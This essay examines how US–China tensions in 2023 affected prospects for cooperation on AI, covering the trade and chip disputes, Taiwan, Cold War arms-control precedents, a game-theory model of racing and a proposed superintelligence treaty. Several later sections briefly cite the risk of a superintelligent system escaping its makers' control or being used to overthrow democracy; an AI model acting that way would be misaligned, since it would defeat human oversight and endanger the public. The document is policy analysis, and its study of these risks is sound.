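# US–China tensions in 2023 and the prospects for cooperation on AI

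## US–China relations at the start of 2023 and what cooperation on AI means

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies, and their companies build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023, relations between the two governments were at their worst in decades. That same year, officials in Washington, Beijing and several other capitals began to treat advanced AI as a danger that, like a pandemic, no country can handle alone. Governments need to talk to each other to manage such a danger together, but by January 2023 much of the regular contact between Washington and Beijing had stopped.

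McCurry (2022), in *Biden-Xi meeting*, a report for the Guardian, described US–China ties as at their lowest level in decades. Kwan, in *Global Impact*, a newsletter of the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong, cited analysts who said much the same, and Plett Usher, in *Spy balloon row*, wrote for the BBC of an all-time low. "All-time low" is too strong, because American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s and the two states had no diplomatic relations until 1979. It is fair to call ties the worst in decades, and they had been declining for about five years.

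### From the tariff war to the Bali meeting

The decline began with trade. In 2018 the Trump administration raised tariffs on Chinese goods over what it regarded as longstanding unfair practices, including pressure on American firms to hand over technology, and China retaliated. By 2020 average tariffs had settled at about 19.3 per cent on Chinese exports to the United States and 21.2 per cent on American exports to China, according to *US-China Tariffs, 2018-2025* on the reference site The Geography of Transport Systems. China also lowered its average duty on other countries' goods from 8 per cent to 6, which put American exporters at a further disadvantage.

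In January 2020 the two sides signed a truce, the "phase one" agreement, in which China promised to buy large amounts of American goods. Bown, a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, found that China fell more than 40 per cent short of its goods commitments for that year. The pandemic struck just as the agreement took effect, which partly excuses the shortfall, but American sceptics could still cite the agreement as a commitment that China had not met. Joe Biden, who became president in January 2021, kept the tariffs.

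By then, technology had become the harder dispute. In *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment' strategy that poses 'unprecedented, severe challenges'*, McDonald (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the American government had put Huawei, China's first global technology brand, on a blacklist that limited its access to chips and crippled its smartphone business. American officials cited security, which Chinese officials called an excuse to hurt young competitors. Export controls became Washington's main tool. They require companies to apply for a government licence, which officials often refuse, before selling listed goods or technology abroad. In October 2022 the Biden administration extended them to the advanced chips that companies use to train AI models.

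The sharpest break, though, came over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory and that US law requires Washington to help arm. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island in August 2022. China began ballistic missile tests and military exercises nearby on 4 August, according to The China Project's *Beijing imposes eight countermeasures and sanctions Pelosi over visit to Taiwan*. It also sanctioned Pelosi herself, according to DW's *China imposes sanctions on Nancy Pelosi after Taiwan visit* (2022).

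On 5 August, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a list of eight further measures, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China cancelled three channels that the two armed forces used to try to prevent or contain accidents: talks between theatre commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, and meetings under an agreement on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on the repatriation of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal matters, transnational crime, counternarcotics and climate change.

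None of the eight items on the list concerned Taiwan. China had practised linkage, which means making cooperation on one matter depend on concessions in another. The alternative is compartmentalisation, which means continuing to cooperate on one matter whatever happens in the others. Linkage appeals to a government that wants to show anger without a fight, because meetings are easy to cancel and the other side may want them badly. Trade, on which Chinese jobs depended, was not on the list. Nor was AI, because the two governments had no official talks on it to suspend.

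Only some of the suspended dialogues resumed within months. Just before Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to fly to Beijing in February 2023, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress founded, reported that the two sides had resumed their climate dialogue. The military dialogues, where a misunderstanding could do the most harm, remained suspended, and the Biden administration was still trying to re-engage China on counternarcotics, especially on the chemicals traffickers use to make fentanyl.

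Biden and Xi Jinping had made the partial recovery possible by meeting in Bali on 14 November 2022, on the eve of the G20 summit. It was their first in-person meeting since Biden took office. The two governments published differing accounts of it.

In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022), Biden promised to keep competing vigorously but insisted that competition "should not veer into conflict". He wanted to keep lines of communication open and work together on climate change, debt relief, health and food security. He also objected to China's conduct in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong and to its coercion of Taiwan. According to the White House, the two presidents agreed that a nuclear war should never be fought and that Blinken would visit China to follow up.

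China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022) includes neither of those last two points. In it, Xi calls Taiwan the first red line in the relationship and says that "suppression and containment" will only strengthen the will of the Chinese people. According to the ministry, Biden gave assurances that the United States sought no new Cold War and no change to China's system, did not support Taiwanese independence, and had no intention to decouple from China, halt its economic development or contain it. The White House recorded only that its one-China policy had not changed, so a Chinese official who relied on the ministry's text would have been counting on promises that Washington had never put in writing.

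According to both accounts, the presidents agreed to keep senior officials in touch, and both named climate change and food security as areas for joint work. The meeting took place sixteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and neither account mentions artificial intelligence.

US–China relations had improved only slightly by the start of 2023. In December an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter came within three metres of each other over the South China Sea, The Irish Times reported. In January Vice-Premier Liu He met Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen in Zurich. Plett Usher judged that the tone had changed more than the substance, because the US was still pressing its allies to restrict chip exports and expanding its military presence in the Philippines. In early February a Chinese balloon drifted over Montana and Blinken postponed his trip.

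### The politics in both capitals

Hostility to the Chinese government was one of the few things on which the parties in Washington agreed. On 10 January 2023 the House, with its new Republican majority, voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (House Republican Cloakroom, *Vote Series I*, 2023). The Hill's *House easily passes resolution to create bipartisan China select committee* lists 146 Democrats in favour; all the votes against came from Democrats. Judy Chu, who chaired the caucus of Asian American members (CAPAC), kept the caucus neutral. In its 2023 statement, she accepted that there were legitimate concerns about Beijing's actions but also pointed to "known risks".

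The U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had less power than its profile suggested. Under the House's *H. Res. 11* (2023), its members, sixteen at most, could investigate the Party's "economic, technological, and security progress" and recommend policy, but could not act on any bill. Its influence came from public hearings, the first of which it held on the evening of 28 February. In the committee's transcript, *The Chinese Communist Party’s Threat to America* (2023), the chairman, Wisconsin Republican Mike Gallagher, speaks of "an existential struggle" over life in the twenty-first century. He said Republicans and Democrats had both been wrong to bet that trade would reform China.

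Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, had gone to Taipei with Pelosi and agreed with the diagnosis, but he wanted a milder response that combined deterrence with investment at home and avoided war with China, cold or hot. He also warned against stereotyping Asian Americans.

Beijing's critics have also called for linkage. Tong Yi, a former political prisoner who testified that evening, had worked in 1993 with dissidents who urged the United States to make trade with China conditional on human rights. She was in a detention cell when she heard over a loudspeaker that President Clinton had separated the two issues. She told the committee that she considered this a betrayal. American politicians who propose AI safety talks with Beijing while other disputes continue have to answer her objection as well as the strategic ones.

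Jude Blanchette, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Plett Usher that the White House believed its record of toughness had earned it room with Congress for diplomacy. That may have been sound politics at home, but Beijing took the same record as evidence that the diplomacy was insincere.

On 6 March 2023, Xi himself told political advisers from business circles that Western countries led by the United States had subjected China to all-round "containment, encirclement and suppression". DW noted that he rarely names individual countries. The Chinese text, CCTV's *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调 正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023), includes context that most foreign reports omitted. Xi was looking back over five years, and he listed the pandemic and a slowing economy alongside foreign pressure. He spent most of the speech reassuring private entrepreneurs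 that the Party regarded them as its own people, and he also asked capable firms to do more for technological self-reliance. The English summary printed below the Chinese text on a China Daily site omits the sentence about containment, which suggests that he meant it primarily for a domestic audience. The Indian broadcaster NDTV linked the accusation to American chip restrictions and Beijing's drive for independence in semiconductors and AI.

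The next day the foreign minister, Qin Gang, told the press that the United States was like a runner who trips his rival instead of running faster (Qin, 2023, *Foreign Minister Qin Gang Meets the Press*). If Washington did not "hit the brake", he said, no guardrails could prevent derailment, and there would surely be conflict. McDonald reported that Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, answered that the United States did not want to contain, suppress or hold back China, only to compete fairly without sliding into conflict.

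The exchange reflected a disagreement about the word "guardrails". American officials meant procedures, such as telephone lines and regular meetings, that keep a continuing rivalry safe. Qin took the term to mean that China should not respond when the United States attacked it. Xi had already said in Bali that the most important guardrail was the set of joint communiqués in which the two countries had settled, among other things, how to handle Taiwan. American officials put safety measures first because they expected the rivalry to last, while Chinese officials thought it had a cause, and that safety measures that left the cause in place mostly protected the side applying the pressure.

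Shi Yinhong of Renmin University told McDonald that since the Bali summit, Washington had approved more weapons for Taiwan, criticised China over Ukraine and put more Chinese companies on export watchlists. Wang Yong of Peking University told The Irish Times that America's domestic troubles had led it to make China a scapegoat, but he acknowledged that Chinese leaders also had to show their public that they could defend the national interest over Taiwan.

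Drew Thompson of the National University of Singapore saw a different obstacle. He told McDonald that Chinese leaders treat strategic issues as too sensitive to discuss, and that this raises the risk of miscalculation. If he was right, talks about AI would have been hard to start even if tensions had been lower.

### Where the two countries stood in AI

Relations reached their low point while AI was advancing rapidly. ChatGPT, which the San Francisco company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, made fluent conversation with a machine commonplace within weeks. On 14 March 2023, a week after Qin's press conference, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model. Two days later the Chinese search company Baidu presented Ernie Bot with recorded demonstrations instead of live ones, and its share price fell during the event. Alibaba showed its own model, Tongyi Qianwen, in April. OpenAI did not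 offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so Chinese companies had their home market largely to themselves, but in the first half of 2023 none of them had a public model that matched GPT-4. Baidu claimed in October that its own model had done so.

China moved faster on regulation. The Cyberspace Administration, the agency that polices the Chinese internet, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April. It issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research that stays out of public use. Providers must respect "core socialist values", use lawfully obtained training data and undergo a security assessment if their service could sway public opinion. The draft had required generated content to be true and accurate, but the softer final text requires providers to take effective measures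 to improve its truth and accuracy. One article encourages international exchange "on an equal footing" and Chinese participation in writing international rules.

The United States had no comparable law. In 2023 it relied on voluntary promises from companies and, from 30 October, on an executive order by Biden that required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. The two governments also had rather different concerns. The Chinese rules dealt mainly with what a chatbot might tell its users, while the American order focused more on weapons, cyberattacks and national security, so delegations discussing "AI risk" could not assume they meant the same thing by it.

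In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a common index, gave Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, a score of 58. The same month, SiliconANGLE reported that the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro. American companies thus still led, while Chinese companies made the strongest models whose weights anyone can download.

### Four kinds of cooperation

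"Cooperation on AI" covers activities that require very different things of a government, so a political climate that rules out one may not affect another.

Exchanging information, including warnings of incidents, is the least demanding form of cooperation. One government tells the other what it has learned about a risk, or calls when an AI system on its territory has caused damage abroad. This is a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misreading without limiting weapons. Neither government gives up a capability, but one has to admit an embarrassment to its rival, and the rival has to answer the call, which the Chinese defence minister declined to do after the balloon incident. The channel for reporting serious AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 is an example of this kind of cooperation.

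Common testing and standards go further. The two countries would agree on how to measure whether a model is dangerous, for example whether it can help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a computer network on its own, and on what result should cause alarm. Scholars and companies can do much of the groundwork in unofficial talks (track 2, or track 1.5 when serving officials attend) before governments take it up in official talks (track 1). But sharing tests can reveal sensitive information. An evaluator who sees how a model attacks a network learns something about attacking networks, and a government that hands over its test questions shows which dangers it has thought about. Companies also have a commercial interest in whose methods become the standard.

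Limits on use are promises not to use AI for certain purposes, whatever models a country owns. The standard example is a promise to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands. Such a promise does not restrict laboratories or industry, so it can be easier to reach than a shared testing programme when neither side wants to do what it forbids. The order from least to most demanding is therefore only rough. Verification, or checking that the other side keeps an agreement, is difficult because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show how far a commander relied on software.

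Limits on AI development are the most demanding form of cooperation. Examples include a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model, a ban on building systems with certain abilities, or a joint pause. Such limits would restrict the technology the two countries are competing over, and neither could accept them without inspecting the other's data centres.

Export controls complicate joint limits on AI development, because the United States already uses them to try to limit Chinese development without Chinese consent. A Chinese official who believes what Xi said in March 2023 has reason to see an American proposal for a joint ceiling as an attempt to contain China by treaty, while an American legislator who believes what Gallagher said in February has reason to expect that Beijing would sign and then cheat. Reliable verification might settle these suspicions, but a more cordial tone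 would not.

### The calendar of 2023

Disputes and openings between the two countries overlapped in 2023, often within days of each other. In July, after two members of Biden's cabinet had travelled to Beijing to steady relations, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on American leadership in new technologies (*Chairman Gallagher's Opening Remarks, Witness Testimony*, 2023). When Biden and Xi met again in November at Woodside, California, Biden still emphasised that the two countries were in competition, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023).

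| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February | An American fighter shoots down the Chinese balloon; Blinken has already postponed his visit to Beijing |
| 28 February | The House select committee holds its first hearing |
| 6 March | Xi accuses the United States of leading the "containment" of China |
| 7 March | Qin Gang warns of "conflict and confrontation" |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
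| 16 March | Baidu presents Ernie Bot |
| 11 April | China publishes draft rules on generative AI |
| 21 May | China bars operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American maker Micron |
| 18–19 June | Blinken makes the postponed visit and meets Xi |
| 3 July | China announces export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips |
| 6–9 July | Yellen visits Beijing |
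| 13 July | China publishes its final rules on generative AI |
| 26 July | The select committee holds a hearing on critical and emerging technologies |
| 9 August | Biden orders restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology |
| 17 October | The United States tightens its chip controls |
| 18 October | Xi announces China's Global AI Governance Initiative |
| 1–2 November | China and the United States both attend the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England |
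| 15 November | Biden and Xi meet at Woodside and agree to reopen military channels and to hold talks on AI |

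## Arguments that tension would block cooperation, and that it would force it

In 2023 analysts disagreed about whether tension between the United States and China would prevent cooperation on AI. Some expected it to, since governments that distrust each other rarely share information or accept limits. Others thought the danger of AI would push the two countries to cooperate, much as the danger of nuclear war had pushed the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate.

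### Reasons to expect deadlock

Distrust was the most obvious obstacle. The Hong Kong philosopher Wong (2023), in *If the U.S. and China Can’t Work Together on AI Regulation*, saw little reason for hope that September. Washington was tightening its curbs on sensitive technology. Beijing's revised Counter-Espionage Law had taken effect on 1 July, and Wong read it as a sign of growing anxiety about leaks. The two governments had no formal way to discuss AI, and their 44-year-old agreement on scientific and technological cooperation was running on a six-month extension. More speculatively, Wong worried that AI systems in each country might learn hostile judgements about the other, because China keeps much of its data behind a firewall and leading American companies do not offer their chatbots there.

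Distrust is especially harmful to agreements that need checking. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, May 2023) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a rival is complying may also see weaknesses that their own side could exploit. Governments have more to fear from such inspections when tension makes them think war is possible.

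Many people in both capitals also saw AI as a contest they must not lose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) gives examples from each. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that pausing American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries. A week earlier Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, had accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing "technological hegemony" and obstructing the progress of others.

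This kind of racing is hard to end through negotiation. According to Lamberth and Scharre, governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horror and usually give more weight to its value. Nuclear weapons cause far worse suffering than chemical ones, yet most states have renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. Officers who expect AI to change warfare will therefore resist limits on it even if they accept that it is dangerous.

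Another reason for pessimism was that either side could tie AI talks to other disputes. Beijing had already suspended other talks because of Taiwan, and it could suspend AI talks too. The more Washington wanted them, the more Beijing could demand in return for attending. American opponents of engagement could also demand concessions, as Tong Yi's testimony showed.

Beijing's most likely demand was an end to the chip controls. *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), published on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, explains the difficulty by separating two meanings of "containment". In the Cold War, the word meant denying a rival power what it needed to expand, which is what the export controls do to China. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses it to mean keeping a dangerous technology under control, as governments mostly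 do with biological weapons. Containment in this second sense needs China's help. The article argues that Washington was unlikely to persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while running a separate system to stop the spread of AI to China.

The Cold War suggests that export controls need not prevent cooperation. Western governments restricted sales of computers and other advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for decades, and Moscow still signed arms treaties. But those treaties dealt with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union already had in abundance, whereas the chip controls withhold the means of making the technology that the two governments would be managing together. Lamberth and Scharre recommend in the same article that Washington constrain China's production of advanced chips and that the two countries take the lead in talks on military AI.

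### Kissinger and Allison's argument

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison 2023) made the best-known case for the opposite view. It appeared in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October 2023, four days before Washington tightened its chip controls. Henry Kissinger, who had been Richard Nixon's national security adviser and secretary of state, had visited Beijing again that July. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, had written a classic study of the Cuban missile crisis. After two years of discussions with technology leaders, they had concluded that the prospect of catastrophe was serious enough for governments to act before anyone could measure the risk.

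They then cited the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union raced for nuclear superiority and together held more than 60,000 weapons at their peak, but also discovered "islands of shared interests". Neither wanted other states to acquire the bomb. Each also feared that terrorists or rogue officers in the other country might get hold of a weapon, so each had a reason to explain how it secured its own. Once both could retaliate after a first strike, they had to accept that neither could win a nuclear war, and they began to limit themselves.

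In 2023 Elon Musk was calling for a six-month pause in AI development, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a global agency to control it. Kissinger and Allison thought these proposals repeated the failures of the 1940s. In 1946 Washington had offered to hand its atomic weapons to an authority under the United Nations if all countries gave up building their own, and Moscow had refused. Kissinger and Allison wrote that no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use against it.

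They also thought that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because companies rather than governments lead its development, nobody can count software, and the technology moves too fast for negotiations that last decades. They expected armed forces to build AI into their defences soon, after which limits would be much harder to agree.

They proposed starting with a private meeting between Biden and Xi around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Only the United States and China could then train the most sophisticated models, so for a short time two governments could do what would later take many. Each leader would explain how he judged the risks, what his government was doing about catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting the dangers. Scientists from both countries would prepare the next round in unofficial talks. Formal negotiations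 and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would follow in time.

In this argument, fear of a common danger produces cooperation, and hostility contributes by making that danger more pressing. A reader who accepted every step could still have expected deadlock in 2023 if they doubted that the leaders were afraid enough. Kissinger and Allison themselves admitted at the end that it was "difficult to be optimistic".

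### The Cold War precedents

The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence that tension can bring rivals to an agreement. In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, President Kennedy put a naval blockade around the island. Kissinger and Allison recall an American intelligence estimate that even after a successful American first strike, the Soviet reply might kill 62 million Americans. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, bargained by letters that took hours to transmit and translate, so Khrushchev had his final reply read on Moscow radio. On 20 June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a hotline, a teleprinter link between the two capitals. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

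Neither agreement required much of its signatories. The hotline limited no weapons and needed no inspectors. Negotiators had tried since 1958 to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how many inspections each side would allow on its own soil, so they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. Both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The Cuban Missile Crisis gave the two leaders a reason to sign, but it did not solve the verification problem, and they settled for a treaty that each could check from outside the other's territory.

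China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Its leaders saw the treaty as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, and China tested its own bomb in October 1964. Kissinger and Allison treat stopping the spread of a weapon as an interest that rivals share, but the interest the superpowers shared in 1963 conflicted partly with China's. A Chinese official who hears an American proposal to stop the spread of AI has reason to ask whether China would be among the countries restricted this time.

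The accords of 1972 are a better test of whether cooperation can survive a bitter quarrel about something else. That April, American bombs damaged Soviet merchant ships in Haiphong, the main port of North Vietnam, which Moscow was arming. On 8 May Nixon announced that the United States was mining the harbour, and two weeks later he flew to Moscow as planned. On 25 May the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how their warships should behave near each other. The next day Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which froze the number of missile launchers.

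Nixon and Kissinger had themselves practised linkage by trying to make progress on arms depend on Soviet help over Vietnam. The summit survived because Soviet leaders kept it separate from the war. They wanted trade and American recognition as equals, and they feared being left out after Nixon's visit to Beijing that February. All of this mattered more to them than Vietnam. Taiwan matters far more to Beijing than Vietnam did to Moscow, so a clash there would test a dialogue on AI much more severely than the mining of Haiphong tested SALT.

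On other occasions tension blocked agreement. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, a summit in Paris collapsed and the talks on a test ban lost momentum. In August 1968 President Johnson was about to announce arms talks when Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia. He cancelled the announcement, and the talks started fifteen months later under his successor. Kissinger and Allison mention neither episode.

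Lamberth and Scharre looked for what separates success from failure across a much longer record. They found that, besides wanting an agreement, governments need clear rules, the ability to comply, a way to check on each other and preferably few parties. The legal form matters little. Governments mostly keep their word because they fear that others will answer a breach in kind, and the restraint can end by accident. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both countries abandoned the restraint they had shown towards cities.

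AI in 2023 met some of these conditions. Two countries dominated the most advanced work, as two had dominated nuclear arms in 1972, but verification was harder. Each superpower could check compliance with SALT I through its own intelligence gathering, whereas a weapon that runs on AI can look the same as one that does not, and a government can change its software as soon as inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre saw more promise in verifying hardware. The computing power behind leading models had grown ten-billionfold between 2010 and 2022, and training one took thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle count. Counting chips alone would not be enough for long, because better methods were halving the computing power needed for a given standard of image recognition every nine months, and people can copy a trained model once it leaks, as they did with Meta's LLaMA in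 March 2023.

There had also been no AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis by 2023. Lamberth and Scharre advised governments to begin with "low hanging fruit", such as rules for how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. That agreement and the US–Soviet hotline are easier to adapt to AI than SALT, because neither depended on counting weapons.

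### A game of restraint and racing

A simple game illustrates the opposing effects of tension and shared danger on cooperation. Suppose each government must choose whether to restrain its most dangerous AI work or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. If only one restrains, it gets 0 and the other gets 3.

Let *p* be the probability that the other government restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be more than 2/3. So although both governments prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, each will race unless it is fairly sure the other will restrain itself.

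The same calculation gives a different threshold when the payoffs change.

| Case | Both restrain | Both race | Race alone | Restrain alone | Restraint pays if *p* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Mutual racing is far more dangerous | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Falling behind hurts more | 4 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 4/5 |
| Early warning lets the restrained side catch up | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
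| Racing alone pays most | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | never |

Shared danger lowers the value of mutual racing, which is why Kissinger and Allison could expect it to bring rivals together. When that value falls from 2 to 0.5, restraint becomes worthwhile once a government sees a one-in-three chance that the other will restrain itself. Tension discourages restraint by lowering *p*, because each side expects the worst of the other, and by making falling behind more frightening. If danger and hostility grow together, their effects can cancel out. With mutual racing worth 0.5 and restraint alone worth −2, the threshold is 5/7, slightly higher than the original. Verification helps by raising *p* and by giving a government that has restrained itself time to react before it loses much.

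The last row, in which racing alone pays 5, is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is worth 2 + 3*p* and restraint 4*p*, so racing is the better choice whatever the value of *p*. Both sides race and get 2, though each would get 4 if both restrained. The other rows are trust dilemmas, in which each side would rather restrain if it could count on the other to do the same.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) claim that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost every mental task, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general. Katzke and Futerman reason that a weapon powerful enough to be worth racing for would also tempt rivals to attack before it was finished, could destroy its maker if it escaped control, and would give whoever ran it the means to overthrow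 democracy at home. They illustrate the dilemma by assigning a value of 10 to mutual restraint, 1 to mutual racing, 2 to racing alone and 0 to restraint alone. (Their printed table swaps the last two values, contradicting their description.) With these values, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side also holds back is above 1/9. That threshold is low because of the numbers they chose, so the argument depends on whether leaders see the stakes that way.

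The simple game leaves out that governments choose repeatedly and can vary how far they restrain themselves, that companies make many of the decisions, and that other countries may race while the two powers hold back. It also treats the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, adds a gap between a leader and a laggard, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

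In this model, the two sides are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A clear leader that fears catastrophe may pause, but the laggard may then race on in the hope of overtaking it. Some uncertainty encourages restraint because neither side can count on winning. Both sides pause voluntarily only if both regard a loss of control as much worse than defeat. The model does not support the hope that American chip controls will bring restraint by widening the gap, because the country that falls behind has the stronger motive to keep going.

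### The race as a trap, a treaty, and a secure lead

By the mid-2020s, the debate in Washington had shifted from whether to talk to Beijing to whether to openly race China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match skilled people at most mental work.

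Abiri argues that the race itself is a trap. He thinks politicians and companies have persuaded themselves that removing safety rules will bring security through a technological lead. This works only if the lead lasts, rules slow innovation and the winner ends up safer, and he thinks all three assumptions are false. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. A country that gives up its safeguards to get ahead therefore loses its advantage within months but is left with the danger, and its rival feels obliged to give up its safeguards too.

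Abiri sees a similar pattern in Beijing. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to master core technologies such as advanced chips, but also warned of AI's unprecedented risks. Abiri acknowledges that his evidence on China is more circumstantial, because the Party does not deliberate in public.

His case is strong on how far each side's fear feeds the other's, but weaker on whether leads last. The September 2026 index scores given earlier show a clear American lead, though they come from a different measure and so do not refute his figure. He also relies on other industries, such as car makers under environmental standards, to argue that good rules speed up innovation, but AI companies may not behave like car makers.

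Other researchers want a binding limit. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely. A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The treaty would forbid training on a scale that companies had already reached, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

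To verify compliance with that ceiling, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and inspectors would monitor how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence with less computing power.

Kissinger and Allison had objected that such schemes require great powers to subordinate their sovereignty. Scher and colleagues' proposal partly answers this objection, because the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council and each would do its own checking. The proposal also assumes distrust from the start. But a government that cannot train large models without foreign inspectors in its data centres has given up some sovereignty, even if it has a seat on the council.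 Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty, that secrets might leak, and that the political will for it does not exist.

Defenders of a secure American lead see those concessions as decisive. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, which argued that a one-sided moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited a plan announced by Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Others, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, say that democracies should get there first so that authoritarian governments do not shape the technology. Defenders also argue that a country well ahead can slow down and test its systems without losing its lead or relying on a rival's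 promises.

Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, use an example to show why this reasoning persuades people. In it, Washington believes that an American superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if the United States does not. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally ruinous, it will build the system. An agreement that reliably cut the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

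The protection a lead offers depends on its size. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This supports the objection to stopping alone, but it also means that a leader has only about half a year for safety work. It also matters whether China is pursuing the same goal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they fear that an American sprint would provoke it to start. Wu's announcement is evidence against their judgement, though it shows a company's ambitions rather than a government programme. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could defeat every countermeasure and strip a rival of its nuclear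 deterrent. If he is right, a country could survive losing the race, and both governments have less reason to run it.

### Four scenarios

These arguments imply four possible scenarios. In the blocked scenario, the two governments do not talk about AI, or they meet only to repeat their complaints. Even if both prefer restraint, they can end up racing, as in the game, because neither believes the other. Signs of this scenario would be one side cancelling AI meetings over Taiwan or trade, and China refusing to discuss safety until Washington relaxes its chip controls.

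Cooperation forced by a crisis would look more like the US–Soviet agreements of 1963. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case. An American company, working with the government, builds a system that can do almost all the work people do remotely. China fears that Washington will use it to develop superintelligence and threatens war. To avoid a nuclear conflict, the two sides agree that China may verify that American development is moving slowly, perhaps in return for older models or a share of the profits. The scenario places the breakthrough in early 2026, but the same reasoning would apply at a later date. An accident that harmed both countries could have the same effect with less danger, because neither would be threatening the other. The clearest sign of cooperation forced by a crisis would be an agreement that leaders made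 personally, soon after a scare, on a matter that officials had failed to settle. A crisis can also end talks, as the U-2 affair and the invasion of Czechoslovakia showed.

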